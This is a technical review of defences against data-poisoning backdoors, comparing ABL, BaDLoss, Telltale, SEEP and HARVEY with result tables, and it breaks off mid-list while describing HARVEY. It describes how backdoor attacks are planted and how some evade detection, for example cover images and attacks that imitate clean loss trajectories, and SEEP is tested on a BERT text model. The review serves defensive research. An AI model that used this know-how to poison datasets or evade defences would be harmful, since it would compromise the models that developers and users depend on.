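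### Loss curves for nine attacks

Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images with each of nine attacks in turn. For each attack they trained a WideResNet-16-1, a small residual network, and recorded its average loss on clean and poisoned images separately.

| Attack | What the attacker does to the images | Loss near zero after two epochs | Final ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Adds a small checkerboard | Yes | 100% |
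| Trojan | Adds a watermark | Yes | 100% |
| Blend | Blends random pixels over the whole image | Yes | 100% |
| Dynamic | Generates a different trigger for each image | Yes | 100% |
| CL (clean-label) | Adds a checkerboard and misleading noise to images of the target class | Yes | 99.83% |
| DFST | Changes the style of the image | Yes | 99.76% |
| SIG (clean-label) | Overlays a wave pattern on images of the target class | No | 99.46% |
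| LBA | Optimises a trigger to act on the network's internal features | No | 99.13% |
| FC | Optimises images so that their internal features match another class | No | 88.52% |

In all nine cases, the loss on poisoned images fell faster than the loss on clean ones during the first few epochs. BadNets, Trojan and Blend gave the same result on two other datasets, GTSRB (photographs of German traffic signs) and a 12-class subset of ImageNet.

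This agrees with the least-squares model of early stopping, in which gradient descent first fits the patterns that many similar inputs share. At a poisoning rate of 10%, 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images carry the trigger, as many as there are in each class. The BadNets trigger is a checkerboard that looks the same in every poisoned image, while photos of airplanes vary in shape, angle and background. When Li and colleagues raised the poisoning rate for BadNets from 1% to 5% and 10%, the loss on the poisoned images fell faster each time.

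Li and colleagues argue that an attacker can't easily keep a backdoor from being learned early. If the trigger is hard to learn, the attack will either fail more often or need more poisoned images, which would make it easier to notice. They conclude that the stronger an attack is, the faster the network learns it.

Their own results support a weaker claim. The three attacks that the network learned more slowly have the lowest ASRs, but SIG and LBA still succeeded more than 99% of the time, so an attacker would lose almost nothing by choosing either. BadNets at a poisoning rate of 1% also reached an ASR of 99.52%, although the network learned it more slowly than at 10%. The network only has to learn a backdoor by the end of training, which lasted 100 epochs in these experiments, and the argument gives no reason why it must do so in the first two.

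Li and colleagues acknowledge a conflicting result from Shen and Sanghavi, who found that networks were more accurate on clean examples early in training. They reply that those experiments covered only simple BadNets attacks. This doesn't resolve the disagreement, because BadNets was among the attacks that Li and colleagues' own network learned within two epochs.

### Why discarding low-loss images fails

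Li and colleagues give two reasons why, despite these curves, a defender can't simply train for five epochs, discard the images with the lowest loss and start again.

The curves show averages, so some poisoned images can still have a high loss when the average is near zero. A filter that removes low-loss images would miss these. If it removed 98% of 5,000 poisoned images, 100 would remain, and the Trojan and Dynamic attacks can succeed with 50 or 100.

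If the defender waits until after about 20 epochs, many clean images also have a low loss, and the filter picks out some of them along with the poisoned ones. By then the network has also learned the backdoor, so the defender has to remove the poisoned images' effect as well as find them.

ABL addresses these problems in turn. In the first stage, a floor under the loss keeps clean images from reaching the very low losses of poisoned ones. The final stage uses a small set of isolated images to unlearn the backdoor, so the defender doesn't need to find every poisoned image.

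### Local gradient ascent

The first stage replaces the loss ℓ of each training example with

sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ

where γ is a floor, which Li and colleagues set to 0.5. They call this *local gradient ascent*. Above the floor the sign is +1 and training proceeds as usual. Below it the objective becomes −ℓ, so minimising the objective raises the loss.

This produces the same training steps as flooding applied to each example separately. With flood level *b* = γ, per-example flooding minimises |ℓ − γ| + γ. The table compares the two objectives for a floor of 0.5.

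| | Local gradient ascent | Per-example flooding |
|---|---|---|
| Objective above the floor | ℓ | ℓ |
| Objective below the floor | −ℓ | 2γ − ℓ |
| Value at ℓ = 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Value at ℓ = 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| Gradient above the floor | ∇ℓ | ∇ℓ |
| Gradient below the floor | −∇ℓ | −∇ℓ |

Below the floor, the two objectives differ only by the constant 2γ, so their gradients are the same. The first stage of ABL is therefore equivalent to iFlood, the per-example method that Xie and colleagues later proposed, with a much higher floor than most image classifiers would use. A loss of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of 0.61 for the given label.

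Ishida and colleagues used flooding to get a better final network, whereas Li and colleagues used it to keep the losses of poisoned and clean images apart long enough to distinguish them. After 20 epochs, the defender ranks the training images by loss and isolates the lowest 1%, which is 500 images on CIFAR-10.

Li and colleagues tested whether the floor is necessary by measuring isolation precision for BadNets at a 10% poisoning rate. Choosing examples at random would give a precision of about 10%.

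| Floor γ | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no floor) | 26% | 89% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Without a floor, 370 of the 500 images isolated from CIFAR-10 were clean. With any of the three floors, all 500 were poisoned.

Li and colleagues infer that the choice of γ, the loss floor, matters little. They found that a higher floor widened the gap in loss between clean and poisoned examples, but that training fluctuated more at 1.5. A clean image held at a loss of 1.5 gets a probability of only 0.22 for its own label, so the network may not classify it correctly.

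BadNets is one of the easiest attacks to isolate, and the choice of γ, ABL's loss floor, seems to matter more for other attacks. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026), which used ABL as a baseline, describes γ as sensitive to the attack because networks learn different triggers at different speeds. It warns that too low a floor can leave the backdoor in place and too high a floor can lower clean accuracy. A defender who doesn't know the attack has no obvious way to tune γ, as with the stopping point in early stopping.

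### Why the floor does not hold the poisoned images

The precision results are hard to explain if the floor applies to every image. Training should then push a poisoned image's loss back up as soon as it falls below 0.5. Poisoned and clean images would both settle around the floor, and ranking them by loss would do little to tell them apart. Li and colleagues say that poisoned images get past the floor because their loss drops so quickly, but this doesn't explain why their loss stays below it.

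One possible explanation, which the paper does not give, is that the upward push almost disappears when the loss is very low. The push on the score of the given label is proportional to 1 − *p*, as in ordinary training. In terms of the loss, this is

1 − e^(−ℓ)

The push is 0.39 at a loss of 0.5, but only 0.01 at a loss of 0.01. A simplified calculation for a single image shows how long the image could remain below the floor. The calculation keeps the scores of the other labels fixed and lowers the score of the given label by exactly 1 − *p* at each step.

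| Starting loss | Probability of the given label | Upward push | Steps to return to a loss of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.607 | 0.393 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.905 | 0.095 | roughly 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.010 | roughly 100 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | roughly 1,000 |

An image whose loss drops just below the floor soon rises back above it, but one whose loss drops far below stays there for a long time. Poisoned images are more likely to drop far. A batch of 128 images contains about 13 with the trigger, and all 13 move the same weights in the same direction. Li and colleagues also used a large learning rate of 0.1 with momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. A few steps could take the loss on triggered images from well above 0.5 to nearly zero. Clean images have less in common with one another, so their losses would tend to cross the floor slowly and turn back.

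This can only be part of the answer, because poisoned images share their upward pushes too, so as a group they should recover faster than the table suggests. Li and colleagues plot only average losses, which don't show whether the losses of individual poisoned images stay near zero or keep bouncing back during the first 20 epochs.

Comparing the floor with the average loss of a batch, as ordinary flooding does, would mostly resolve the puzzle. Suppose a batch of ten has one poisoned image with a loss of 0.01 and nine clean images with a loss of 0.55 each. The average is 0.496, just below the floor, so the step reverses for every image. The upward push is 0.42 for each clean image and 0.01 for the poisoned one. The clean images' losses would therefore hover around 0.55 while the poisoned image's loss stayed close to zero, giving the separation that ABL relies on.

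### Flooding and label smoothing as isolators

Li and colleagues tried flooding as the first stage of ABL, with a flood level of 0.5, and left the rest of the method unchanged. They tested it against BadNets, Trojan, Blend and Dynamic on CIFAR-10. The results were similar to those of local gradient ascent, though local gradient ascent gave a slightly lower ASR against Blend and Dynamic.

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* compares local gradient ascent with flooding, but how much the comparison means depends on which kind of flooding was used. The paper gives the per-example formula, which has the same gradient as local gradient ascent. If the experiments used that formula, the small differences can only come from chance or from other details of the runs. But the paper cites Ishida and colleagues, whose method uses the batch average. If the experiments used that version, the result is more informative,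 because it shows that a floor under the average loss isolates poisoned images nearly as well as a floor under each example's loss. BackdoorBench's *defense.abl*, an implementation of ABL for comparing defences, offers local gradient ascent and flooding as settings for the first stage.

Label smoothing, which trains on softened labels, worked much worse. Li and colleagues used smoothing values of 0.2 and 0.4 and isolated the images on which the network was most confident. Even at 0.4, the defence did poorly against the Dynamic, Trojan and Blend attacks. The researchers suggest that the network was about equally confident on clean and poisoned images.

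The shape of the gradient would explain that. With ten classes and a smoothing value of 0.4, the usual formula gives the labelled class a target probability of 0.64 instead of 1, and the downward push on its score is *p* − 0.64. At *p* = 0.99 this is 0.35, compared with 0.01 for gradient ascent. The push from label smoothing grows as the model's confidence rises above the target, so poisoned images end up at about the same confidence as clean ones. The failure of label smoothing is consistent with the idea that flooding separates the two groups because the push from flooding fades, but doesn't prove it.

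Activation clustering and spectral signature analysis are earlier detection methods that use the network's internal features. The first splits the examples of a class into groups, and the second looks for outliers. Li and colleagues used each method to isolate 1% of CIFAR-10. Both had high precision for BadNets and Trojan but did poorly on Blend, Dynamic, SIG and CL, where ABL was more precise. Most of these four attacks alter the whole image, which may leave less distinctive traces in the internal features than a small patch does.

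### Unlearning the isolated images

Before it starts to unlearn the backdoor, ABL trains for another 60 epochs on the whole dataset, including the isolated images, with an ordinary loss and no floor. This raises the clean accuracy, which the floor had held down, and also lets the network learn the backdoor thoroughly.

In the last 20 epochs, the objective is

(average loss on the remaining images) − (average loss on the isolated images)

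Minimising this objective lowers the loss on the remaining images and raises it on the isolated ones. Li and colleagues call the second part *global gradient ascent* because it sets no lower or upper limit on the loss. They use a learning rate of 0.0001, a thousandth of the initial rate.

Unlearning 500 isolated images can remove a backdoor even while the model trains on 4,500 other poisoned images, partly because the objective averages the loss over the isolated and remaining images separately. Each isolated image has a weight of 1/500, and each remaining image has a weight of 1/49,500. The isolated images therefore have a total weight of 1, while the 4,500 remaining poisoned images have a total weight of about 0.09. If all the poisoned images have similar losses, the push to unlearn the trigger is about eleven times as strong as the push to keep it.

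The same weighting makes it more harmful to isolate a clean image by mistake. The image counts 99 times as much as it would outside the isolated set, and training pushes the network away from its correct label. Isolation without a floor has 26% precision, so about three quarters of the images treated this way would be clean.

Under the 1 − *p* rule, unlearning starts slowly and then speeds up. At first, the network fits the poisoned images almost perfectly, so the upward push is weak. As their loss rises, the push grows towards its maximum of 1. Nothing in the objective stops unlearning once the network has forgotten the trigger, so the small learning rate and the fixed number of epochs have to limit the damage.

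### Results on ten attacks

For the main experiments, Li and colleagues added a tenth attack, CBA, which builds its trigger by combining features of ordinary images. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 10%. The undefended ASR for CBA is calculated from the reported average.

| Attack | ASR, no defence | ASR, ABL | Clean accuracy, ABL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 3.04% | 86.11% |
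| Trojan | 100% | 3.81% | 87.46% |
| Blend | 100% | 16.23% | 84.06% |
| Dynamic | 100% | 18.46% | 85.34% |
| SIG | 99.46% | 0.09% | 88.27% |
| CL | 99.83% | 0% | 89.03% |
| FC | 88.52% | 0.08% | 82.36% |
| DFST | 99.76% | 5.33% | 79.78% |
| LBA | 99.13% | 0.06% | 80.52% |
| CBA | about 91% | 29.81% | 84.66% |
| Average | 97.73% | 7.69% | 84.76% |

ABL cut the average ASR from 97.73% to 7.69%. On the other two datasets, the average fell to 7.27% (GTSRB) and 6.00% (the ImageNet subset). ABL remained less effective against Blend on both, with ASRs of 24.59% and 21.42% respectively.

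How quickly the network learns an attack is a poor guide to how well ABL as a whole defends against it. ABL did very well against SIG, LBA and FC, the three attacks that the network learned most slowly. It did worst against CBA, for which there is no loss curve, and against Blend and Dynamic, which the network learned within two epochs. ABL needs to isolate only 500 images, so it can still stop a slowly learned attack if the easiest tenth of the poisoned images have a lower loss than all the clean ones.

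Li and colleagues suspect that Blend is hard to isolate and unlearn because its trigger mixes with the background and resembles patterns that occur in clean images. They say the same of SIG, but ABL reduced SIG's attack success rate to 0.09% on CIFAR-10 and to about 5% or less on the other datasets, so the explanation is incomplete.

Another of their experiments suggests that the difficulty with Blend lies in isolating the poisoned images, because unlearning can remove the backdoor when given suitable examples. They took networks that already had a backdoor and used Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a likely trigger from the network and some clean images. They then ran gradient ascent on 500 reconstructed trigger patterns instead of isolated images. This lowered ASR for Blend to 1.17%, compared with 16.23% for the full method, though clean accuracy was about a point lower. This version also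 needs clean data, about 1% of the training set.

After ABL, four attacks had an ASR below 0.1%, which is too low for a network that has merely forgotten the trigger. If a network with 89% accuracy spreads its 11% of errors evenly over the nine other classes, it assigns about 1.2% of ordinary images from other classes to the target class. The network has probably learned to avoid the target class when the trigger is present, which would be a natural result of gradient ascent with no upper limit on the loss. This is much safer than a working backdoor, but the trigger still affects the output. An attacker might be able to use it to stop the network from recognising images that do belong to the target class, and the ASR would not reveal this because it covers only images from other classes.

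Three other defences did worse than ABL on average. Fine-pruning, which removes units from the network, left an average ASR of 75.07%. Mode connectivity repair, which searches for a safer network along a path between trained ones, left 24.38%. Neural attention distillation, which fine-tunes the network under the guidance of a second one, left 20.40%. However, distillation clearly beat ABL on Blend, with an ASR of 4.56%. It used 5% clean data in these experiments, while ABL used none.

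### The cost on clean data

A defender who doesn't know whether a dataset is poisoned will sometimes use ABL on a clean one. All the isolated images are then clean, and the network spends 20 epochs unlearning correct labels. Li and colleagues measured the loss in accuracy:

| Clean dataset | Ordinary training | ABL |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.12% | 88.41% |
| GTSRB | 97.87% | 96.41% |
| ImageNet subset | 89.93% | 88.31% |

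The differences are small, between 0.7 and 1.6 points, but the true loss of accuracy is probably larger. ABL's 60 epochs of ordinary training used augmentation, which usually raises accuracy, while Li and colleagues trained the undefended networks without it because it can weaken backdoors. This mismatch also affects the results on poisoned data, where clean accuracy was on average 1.2 points higher with ABL than without. Comparing ABL with an undefended network trained on the same augmented images would give a better estimate.

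### Unlearning compared with retraining

Instead of unlearning the poisoned images, a defender who has isolated them could discard them and train a new network on the rest. Li and colleagues compared this and several other options on CIFAR-10 with BadNets at a poisoning rate of 10%, after isolating either 20% or 1% of the images.

| What happens to the isolated images | ASR, 20% isolated | Clean accuracy, 20% isolated | ASR, 1% isolated | Clean accuracy, 1% isolated |
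|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender shuffles their labels and trains further | 30.23% | 83.76% | 99.98% | 82.76% |
| A network trained on the rest relabels them | 21.26% | 84.38% | 100% | 83.91% |
| Defender discards them and fine-tunes all layers | 99.12% | 83.64% | 100% | 85.02% |
| Defender discards them and fine-tunes the last layer | 22.33% | 77.65% | 100% | 67.32% |
| Defender discards them and retrains from scratch | 11.21% | 86.02% | 100% | 85.24% |
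| ABL unlearns them | 3.04% | 86.11% | 3.04% | 86.11% |

With 1% of the training data isolated, every method except ABL failed. Retraining was expected to fail, because 4,500 poisoned images stayed in the training set. Unlearning has a clear advantage here, since a defender can often confidently identify a few hundred poisoned images but not all 5,000.

The comparison at 20% is less clear. ABL's figures are identical in both settings and match the main results, for which Li and colleagues isolated 1%, so they probably didn't run ABL separately at 20%. Elsewhere they report that isolating more images lowers both ASR and clean accuracy, because the network then unlearns more clean images, and they recommend isolating less than 5%. At 20%, at least half of the isolated images must be clean.

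ABL at its preferred setting therefore gives an ASR about eight points lower than retraining after 20% isolation, with the same accuracy. Retraining still left an ASR of 11.21%, which suggests that a few poisoned images had losses too high to fall in the lowest 20%, as Li and colleagues warned. But a retrained network is never trained on the images the defender discards, so it is less likely to develop the aversion to a trigger that ascent can produce. A defender with a more accurate way to find poisoned images might still prefer to retrain.

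### How much poison ABL can handle

Li and colleagues also kept the isolated share at 1% and raised the poisoning rate to 50% and 70%. Without a defence, all four attacks had an ASR of 100% at both rates.

| Attack | ASR with ABL, 10% poisoned | 50% poisoned | 70% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3.04% | 4.98% | 5.02% |
| Trojan | 3.81% | 16.11% | 29.29% |
| Blend | 16.23% | 27.28% | 62.28% |
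| Dynamic | 18.46% | 25.74% | 69.36% |

When 50% of the images are poisoned, ABL still removes most of the backdoor, though clean accuracy is two to five points lower than without ABL. At 70%, it fails against the Blend and Dynamic attacks, though Li and colleagues remark that nobody should train on a dataset with that much poison. The weights in the unlearning objective are consistent with these results. The isolated set has a total weight of 1, while the poisoned images outside it have a total weight of about 0.5 at 50% poisoning and 0.7 at 70%. The objective still gives more weight to unlearning the backdoor than to keeping it, but the margin is much smaller than at 10%.

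Low poisoning rates are a more realistic concern. At a rate of 1%, ABL reduced ASR to 3.01% for BadNets, 3.16% for Trojan, 8.58% for Blend and 13.36% for Dynamic, slightly better than at 10%. At 1%, the isolated set is as large as the poisoned set, so in principle it can contain every poisoned image.

Li and colleagues did not report results for lower poisoning rates, at which some attacks still work. ABL assumes that the isolated share is much smaller than the poisoned share. If it isolates 500 images when only 50 are poisoned, at least 90% of the images it unlearns are clean. The small loss of accuracy on entirely clean datasets suggests that the network would remain accurate, but it is unclear whether it would also lose the backdoor. A trigger that appears in so few images also forms a weaker pattern, so the network should learn it later, and the poisoned images might not be among the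 500 with the lowest loss.

The timing of isolation matters less. When Li and colleagues isolated images after 10, 20, 30 or 40 epochs, ASR ranged from 1.12% to 4.05% for BadNets and from 18.46% to 25.33% for Dynamic. The results probably vary little because the floor keeps the loss on clean images from falling as low as the loss on poisoned images.

However, ABL isolates images only once. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* points out that the set then stays fixed, so later training can't correct a mistake. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* found that existing defences fail when a dataset contains several backdoors. A single ranking is also risky in that case, because the 500 images with the lowest loss might all carry the trigger that is easiest to learn, and the network would keep the other backdoors.

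## The case for using the whole loss trajectory, and for splitting the data repeatedly

ABL's single ranking works only if the poisoned images have the lowest losses when the ranking is made. A defender could instead record each example's loss trajectory, meaning its losses from epoch to epoch, and look for unusual trajectories without assuming that networks learn poison early or late. The defender could also keep the assumption that poisoned examples have low losses but split the data several times, so that later rounds can correct earlier mistakes.

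### Trajectories that differ in either direction

*Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* uses a method called BaDLoss to look for unusual loss trajectories. In tests of seven attacks on CIFAR-10, one at a time, the average loss on poisoned images always followed a different course from the average loss on clean images. The network learned some attacks faster than clean images and others more slowly. With Narcissus, a clean-label attack that optimises its trigger and needs only 25 poisoned images, the poisoned loss was higher than the clean loss until epoch 10 and lower afterwards.

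BaDLoss therefore treats any large departure from the clean pattern as suspicious:

1. The defender includes 250 examples known to be clean in the training set and trains a network for 30% of the usual number of epochs.
2. After each epoch, the defender records the loss of every training example. Epochs in which the average loss suddenly doubles don't count, because such spikes are common when a dataset contains several attacks.
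3. For each example, the defender finds the 50 known clean trajectories closest to its own and calculates an anomaly score from the distances.
4. The defender removes the 40% of examples with the highest scores and trains a new network from scratch on the rest.

If *s* is the list of an example's losses and *g* is the list for a known clean example, the score is

Σ ln(‖*s* − *g*‖ + 10⁻⁸)

where the sum covers the 50 nearest clean trajectories and ‖*s* − *g*‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance. The small constant only prevents the logarithm of zero. The following invented trajectories, three epochs long, show what the distance measures.

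| Example | Loss at epochs 1, 2 and 3 | Distance from the known clean example |
|---|---|---|
| Known clean example | 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 | 0 |
| Another clean image | 1.9, 1.1, 0.6 | 0.17 |
| Poisoned, learned early | 0.5, 0.1, 0.0 | 1.82 |
| Poisoned, learned late | 2.5, 2.0, 1.5 | 1.50 |
| Poisoned, slow at first and then fast | 2.6, 1.0, 0.1 | 0.72 |

The last example has exactly the same loss as the known clean one at the second epoch, so a cut-off at that epoch could not catch it, but the full loss trajectory distinguishes the two.

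The score uses the nearest 50 trajectories instead of an average over all 250 because clean images also vary. A clean image that is difficult for the network gets a low score if enough of the 250 images were difficult in the same way, but it looks poisoned if none of them were.

### How BaDLoss performs

The researchers tested BaDLoss mainly on datasets that contained several attacks at once, with at most one trigger per image. They used seven attacks on CIFAR-10, six on GTSRB, and five each on ImageNet and its ten-class subset, Imagenette. Without a defence, the networks learned most of the backdoors while losing less than one percentage point of clean accuracy.

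| Dataset | Images poisoned | Average ASR, no defence | Average ASR, BaDLoss | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, BaDLoss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | about 8% | 81.12% | 7.98% | 91.76% | 88.43% |
| GTSRB | about 10% | 89.24% | 10.29% | 97.09% | 94.75% |
| Imagenette | about 9% | 72.81% | 19.17% | 90.85% | 85.58% |
| ImageNet | 0.28% | 88.57% | 15.61% | 57.99% | 54.49% |

Some attacks succeeded more often than the averages suggest. A clean-label attack that adds a wave pattern still had an ASR of 33.52% on CIFAR-10, 46.00% on ImageNet and 53.18% on Imagenette. An attack that alters the frequencies in the image still had an ASR of 49.32% on GTSRB. The ASR also varied with the network. On CIFAR-10, an attack that blends in random noise had an ASR of 3.26% when the defender used a ResNet-18 and 77.53% with a ResNet-34. Even for the ResNet-50 in the main experiments, the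 paper gives two averages for the same CIFAR-10 setting, 7.98% and 11.35%, and the blended-noise attack accounts for almost all of the difference.

BaDLoss removes far more data than the attacker poisoned, and it seems to need to. The CIFAR-10 results for different cut-offs show this:

| Share of examples removed | Average ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.24% | 91.33% |
| 20% | 60.24% | 90.95% |
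| 30% | 33.25% | 89.88% |
| 40% | 11.35% | 88.43% |
| 50% | 6.39% | 85.75% |
| 70% | 5.75% | 80.30% |

Removing 10% of the images could have removed all the poison, but it left the backdoors intact. Many clean images must therefore have had stranger trajectories than the poisoned ones. At the 40% cut-off, at least four fifths of the removed images were clean. The score is still much better than chance, since the 40% removed from GTSRB included 95.1% of the poisoned images.

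The large cut-off also complicates the comparison with low-loss filtering. The researchers found ABL's unlearning unstable, so they tested a version that discarded the 15% of images with the lowest loss and retrained. This version left an average ASR of 63.87% on CIFAR-10, close to the 60.24% that BaDLoss leaves after removing 20%. Much of BaDLoss's advantage may come from removing more data, and the experiments don't show how low-loss filtering would perform if it also removed 40%.

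The researchers chose the 40% cut-off using ASR on CIFAR-10, then applied it to the other datasets without further tuning. The results suggest that it carries over reasonably well.

With only one attack in the dataset, BaDLoss lowered the average ASR from 79.20% to 4.02% on CIFAR-10 and from 74.04% to 13.05% on Imagenette. On GTSRB, it lowered ASR only from 74.41% to 32.70%, which is worse than its result with six attacks at once. The reason is unclear. Average clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by almost seven points because the defender still discarded 40% of the images, even though about 1% carried a trigger.

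An attacker who knows about BaDLoss could try to imitate clean trajectories, for instance by adjusting the poisoning rate until the network learns the trigger at a normal speed. The researchers think optimising triggers for this purpose would take too many training runs to be practical, but they didn't test such an attack.

### Looking for poison after training has converged

BaDLoss uses the early part of training, when losses are still falling. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, discard that part and examine how losses fluctuate once training has nearly converged. They designed their method, Telltale, for companies that collect data from many contributors and sell it to model developers. Such a company wants to clean a dataset once, without trusted examples or knowing what attack it might contain.

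Their loss curves also show that networks don't always learn poison first. With a white square as the trigger, the loss on poisoned images stayed below the clean loss. With a *partial* backdoor, which works only on images from one source class, the loss on poisoned images was often higher than the clean loss. To make a partial backdoor, the attacker also adds cover images, which have the trigger but keep their true labels, so the network has to learn when to ignore the trigger.

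Gao and colleagues found that the loss on images poisoned by the Narcissus attack stayed above the clean loss throughout 400 epochs, whereas BaDLoss reports that it fell below the clean loss after epoch 10. Both studies poisoned 0.05% of the images in CIFAR-10, but BaDLoss used a ResNet-50 with batches of 128, while Gao and colleagues used a ResNet-18 with batches of 4. The same attack can therefore produce a high or a low loss late in training, possibly depending on the defender's set-up.

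Telltale has four steps:

1. **Truncation.** The defender trains a network in the usual way, records every example's loss after each epoch, and drops the epochs before the validation loss levels off. In most of the CIFAR-10 experiments, this left about the last 30 of 120 epochs.
2. **Compression.** An LSTM encoder, a network designed for sequences, turns each remaining trajectory into a shorter list of numbers. This is meant to reduce noise.
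3. **Spectral transformation.** A Fourier transform describes each list as a sum of waves. Each wave has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position).
4. **Clustering.** An algorithm called DBSCAN groups examples that lie close together and marks isolated ones as outliers. Poisoned examples should fall outside the main clean cluster.

A Fourier transform might help because it can distinguish examples that have the same average loss but whose losses fluctuate at different speeds. For example, the loss sequences 0.1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 contain the same values in a different order, so their averages are equal. The transform of the first has an amplitude of 0.4 at the highest frequency and zero at the next lower one. For the second, the amplitudes at those frequencies are zero and 0.28.

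Telltale is harder to interpret because its transform acts on the encoder's output, not on the losses, so its frequencies may not correspond to fluctuations between epochs. A Fourier transform adds no information, but describing the result by amplitude and phase changes the distances between examples, which clustering algorithms rely on.

DBSCAN does not require the number of clusters to be set in advance. This matters because most datasets are probably clean. When Gao and colleagues instead used *k*-means, set to form two clusters, it marked 50.97% of the images in a clean dataset as poisoned.

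The table gives a selection of their results. Except in the unpoisoned dataset, attackers had poisoned between 0.05% and 5% of the examples.

| Dataset and attack | Poisoned examples detected | Clean examples wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 99.90% | 0.17% |
| CIFAR-10, Blend | 99.75% | 0.14% |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet (slightly warps the image) | 97.32% | 0.22% |
| CIFAR-10, Narcissus | 96.00% | 0.61% |
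| CIFAR-10, partial backdoor | 97.35% | 0.31% |
| CIFAR-10, attack designed to hide in the network's internal features | 95.33% | 1.97% |
| CIFAR-10, no poison | – | 1.24% |
| ImageNet, partial backdoor | 98.65% | 0.75% |
| AudioMNIST (spoken digits), inserted noise | 94.65% | 0.27% |
| IMDB (film reviews), misspelled word | 99.42% | 0.17% |
| APPA-REAL (estimating age from faces), white square | 100% | 0.04% |

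Some of these results, though still very good, fall outside the limits Gao and colleagues claim for all their evaluations, which are at least 95.52% detection and at most 0.61% of clean examples flagged. Telltale also works when the output is a number, such as a person's age, because it needs only a loss for each example.

Telltale's main advantage over BaDLoss is its low rate of false alarms. Against the Narcissus attack, it found 24 of the 25 poisoned images and flagged about 300 clean ones. Isolation precision was therefore only about 7%, but losing 300 images out of 50,000 hardly matters, whereas BaDLoss would discard 20,000.

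Gao and colleagues report only how many poisoned examples they detected, not the attack success rate after training a new network on the remaining data. Telltale missed 67 of the images poisoned with WaNet, and Li and colleagues found that some other attacks work with as few as 50 poisoned images. The missed images may be less dangerous than this suggests, because the original network did not assign 40 of them to the attacker's class and so had not learned the backdoor from those 40.

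Each step seems to matter. Without truncation, detection of Narcissus fell from 96% to 84%, and false alarms rose from 0.61% to 4.34%. Removing the spectral transformation in a BadNets test lowered detection to 83.30% and raised false alarms to 40.10%. This second result may exaggerate the value of the transformation, because DBSCAN uses a fixed distance to decide which examples are neighbours, and distances are on a different scale without the transformation. If the researchers did not readjust that fixed distance, the clustering could have failed even if the groups were still separate.

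It is also unclear whether one training schedule would work against every attack. Gao and colleagues trained for 400 epochs with very small batches against Narcissus, but for 120 epochs against most other attacks on CIFAR-10.

### Growing a set of suspects in text data

A text classifier may go through the data only three times during fine-tuning, which leaves little trajectory to analyse. *SEEP* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which needs no clean data, uses the trajectory only to find a few examples that are very likely to be poisoned, then searches for others that resemble them.

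For each training example, SEEP calculates

μ = (1/*E*) Σ 1/(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the probability of the given label after each of *E* epochs. Very confident predictions have an enormous effect on this average. Consider two examples:

| Probability of the given label after each epoch | Average probability | μ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.97, 0.97 | 0.970 | 33 |
| 0.90, 0.99, 0.999 | 0.963 | 370 |

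The average probability is slightly higher for the first example, but μ is eleven times as high for the second. SEEP therefore still assumes that poisoned examples reach an unusually low loss, but not that they do so at a particular epoch. One very confident epoch at the end can dominate the measure, so it is a poor indicator of which examples the model learns first. Poison that a language model learns late but fits very closely would still stand out.

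The defender takes the 1% of examples with the highest μ as seeds, which SEEP then uses to find the remaining poisoned examples. The 1% cutoff was cautious, because He and colleagues found in a preliminary test with inserted nonsense words on SST-2 that poisoned examples typically made up the top 5%.

The method finds more suspects by comparing examples in the last hidden layer of the fine-tuned model. It adds the nearest neighbours of each seed to the suspected set, then the neighbours of those, and so on. It also estimates how densely the seeds are packed in different parts of the layer's space, and stops when this density is low on average around the newly added neighbours. The defender then removes all the suspects.

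He and colleagues tested SEEP with BERT on four text datasets, against attacks that insert words, add sentences, change syntax or replace words with synonyms. They report considerably lower ASR than with other recent defences and high accuracy on clean text, including at low poisoning rates. Their main experiments poisoned 20% of the training data. In SST-2, removing only the seeds was not an adequate defence, because SEEP started with about 670 seeds and had to find some 13,500 poisoned reviews.

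The search works only if poisoned examples lie close together in the hidden layer and apart from clean ones. An attacker can interfere with this separation by adding examples that contain the trigger but keep their correct labels. Gao and colleagues describe such an attack on image classifiers, which has evaded several defences based on internal features. SEEP also shares ABL's problem at poisoning rates far below 1%, because most of its seeds are then bound to be clean.

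### Learning the backdoor in order to find it

A defender can also improve a split by using it to train a new reference model and then splitting the data again. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (2023) does this by building up a model of the clean task. The method relies on a set of trusted examples and treats poison like label noise, which that model should fit poorly. *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-Time Backdoor Defense* (2024) also isolates suspected examples over several rounds.

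*Two Sides of the Same Coin* reverses the aim with HARVEY, a method that trains a reference model to learn the backdoor as thoroughly as possible and forget the clean task, so that only poisoned examples have a low loss. The paper argues that this is easier than learning to recognise clean data, because a trigger is simpler than the features of ten or two hundred classes. HARVEY also needs no trusted examples.

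HARVEY has four stages:

1. **First split.** The defender trains a network on all the data for 20 epochs. The half of the examples with the lowest loss becomes the suspected set, and the other half becomes the presumed clean set.
2. **Learning the backdoor.** The defender starts a new network, the reference model, and repeats the following steps for 20 rounds:
   - Train for ten epochs on the suspected examples with ABL's local gradient ascent and a very low floor of 0.01.
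   - Train for one epoch to raise the loss on presumed clean examples that the model still classifies as labelled.
   - Calculate the loss of every example in the dataset and split the data again at a fixed threshold.
   - Use the half of the newly suspected examples with the lowest loss for training in the next round, along with a few examples from any class that has almost disappeared.
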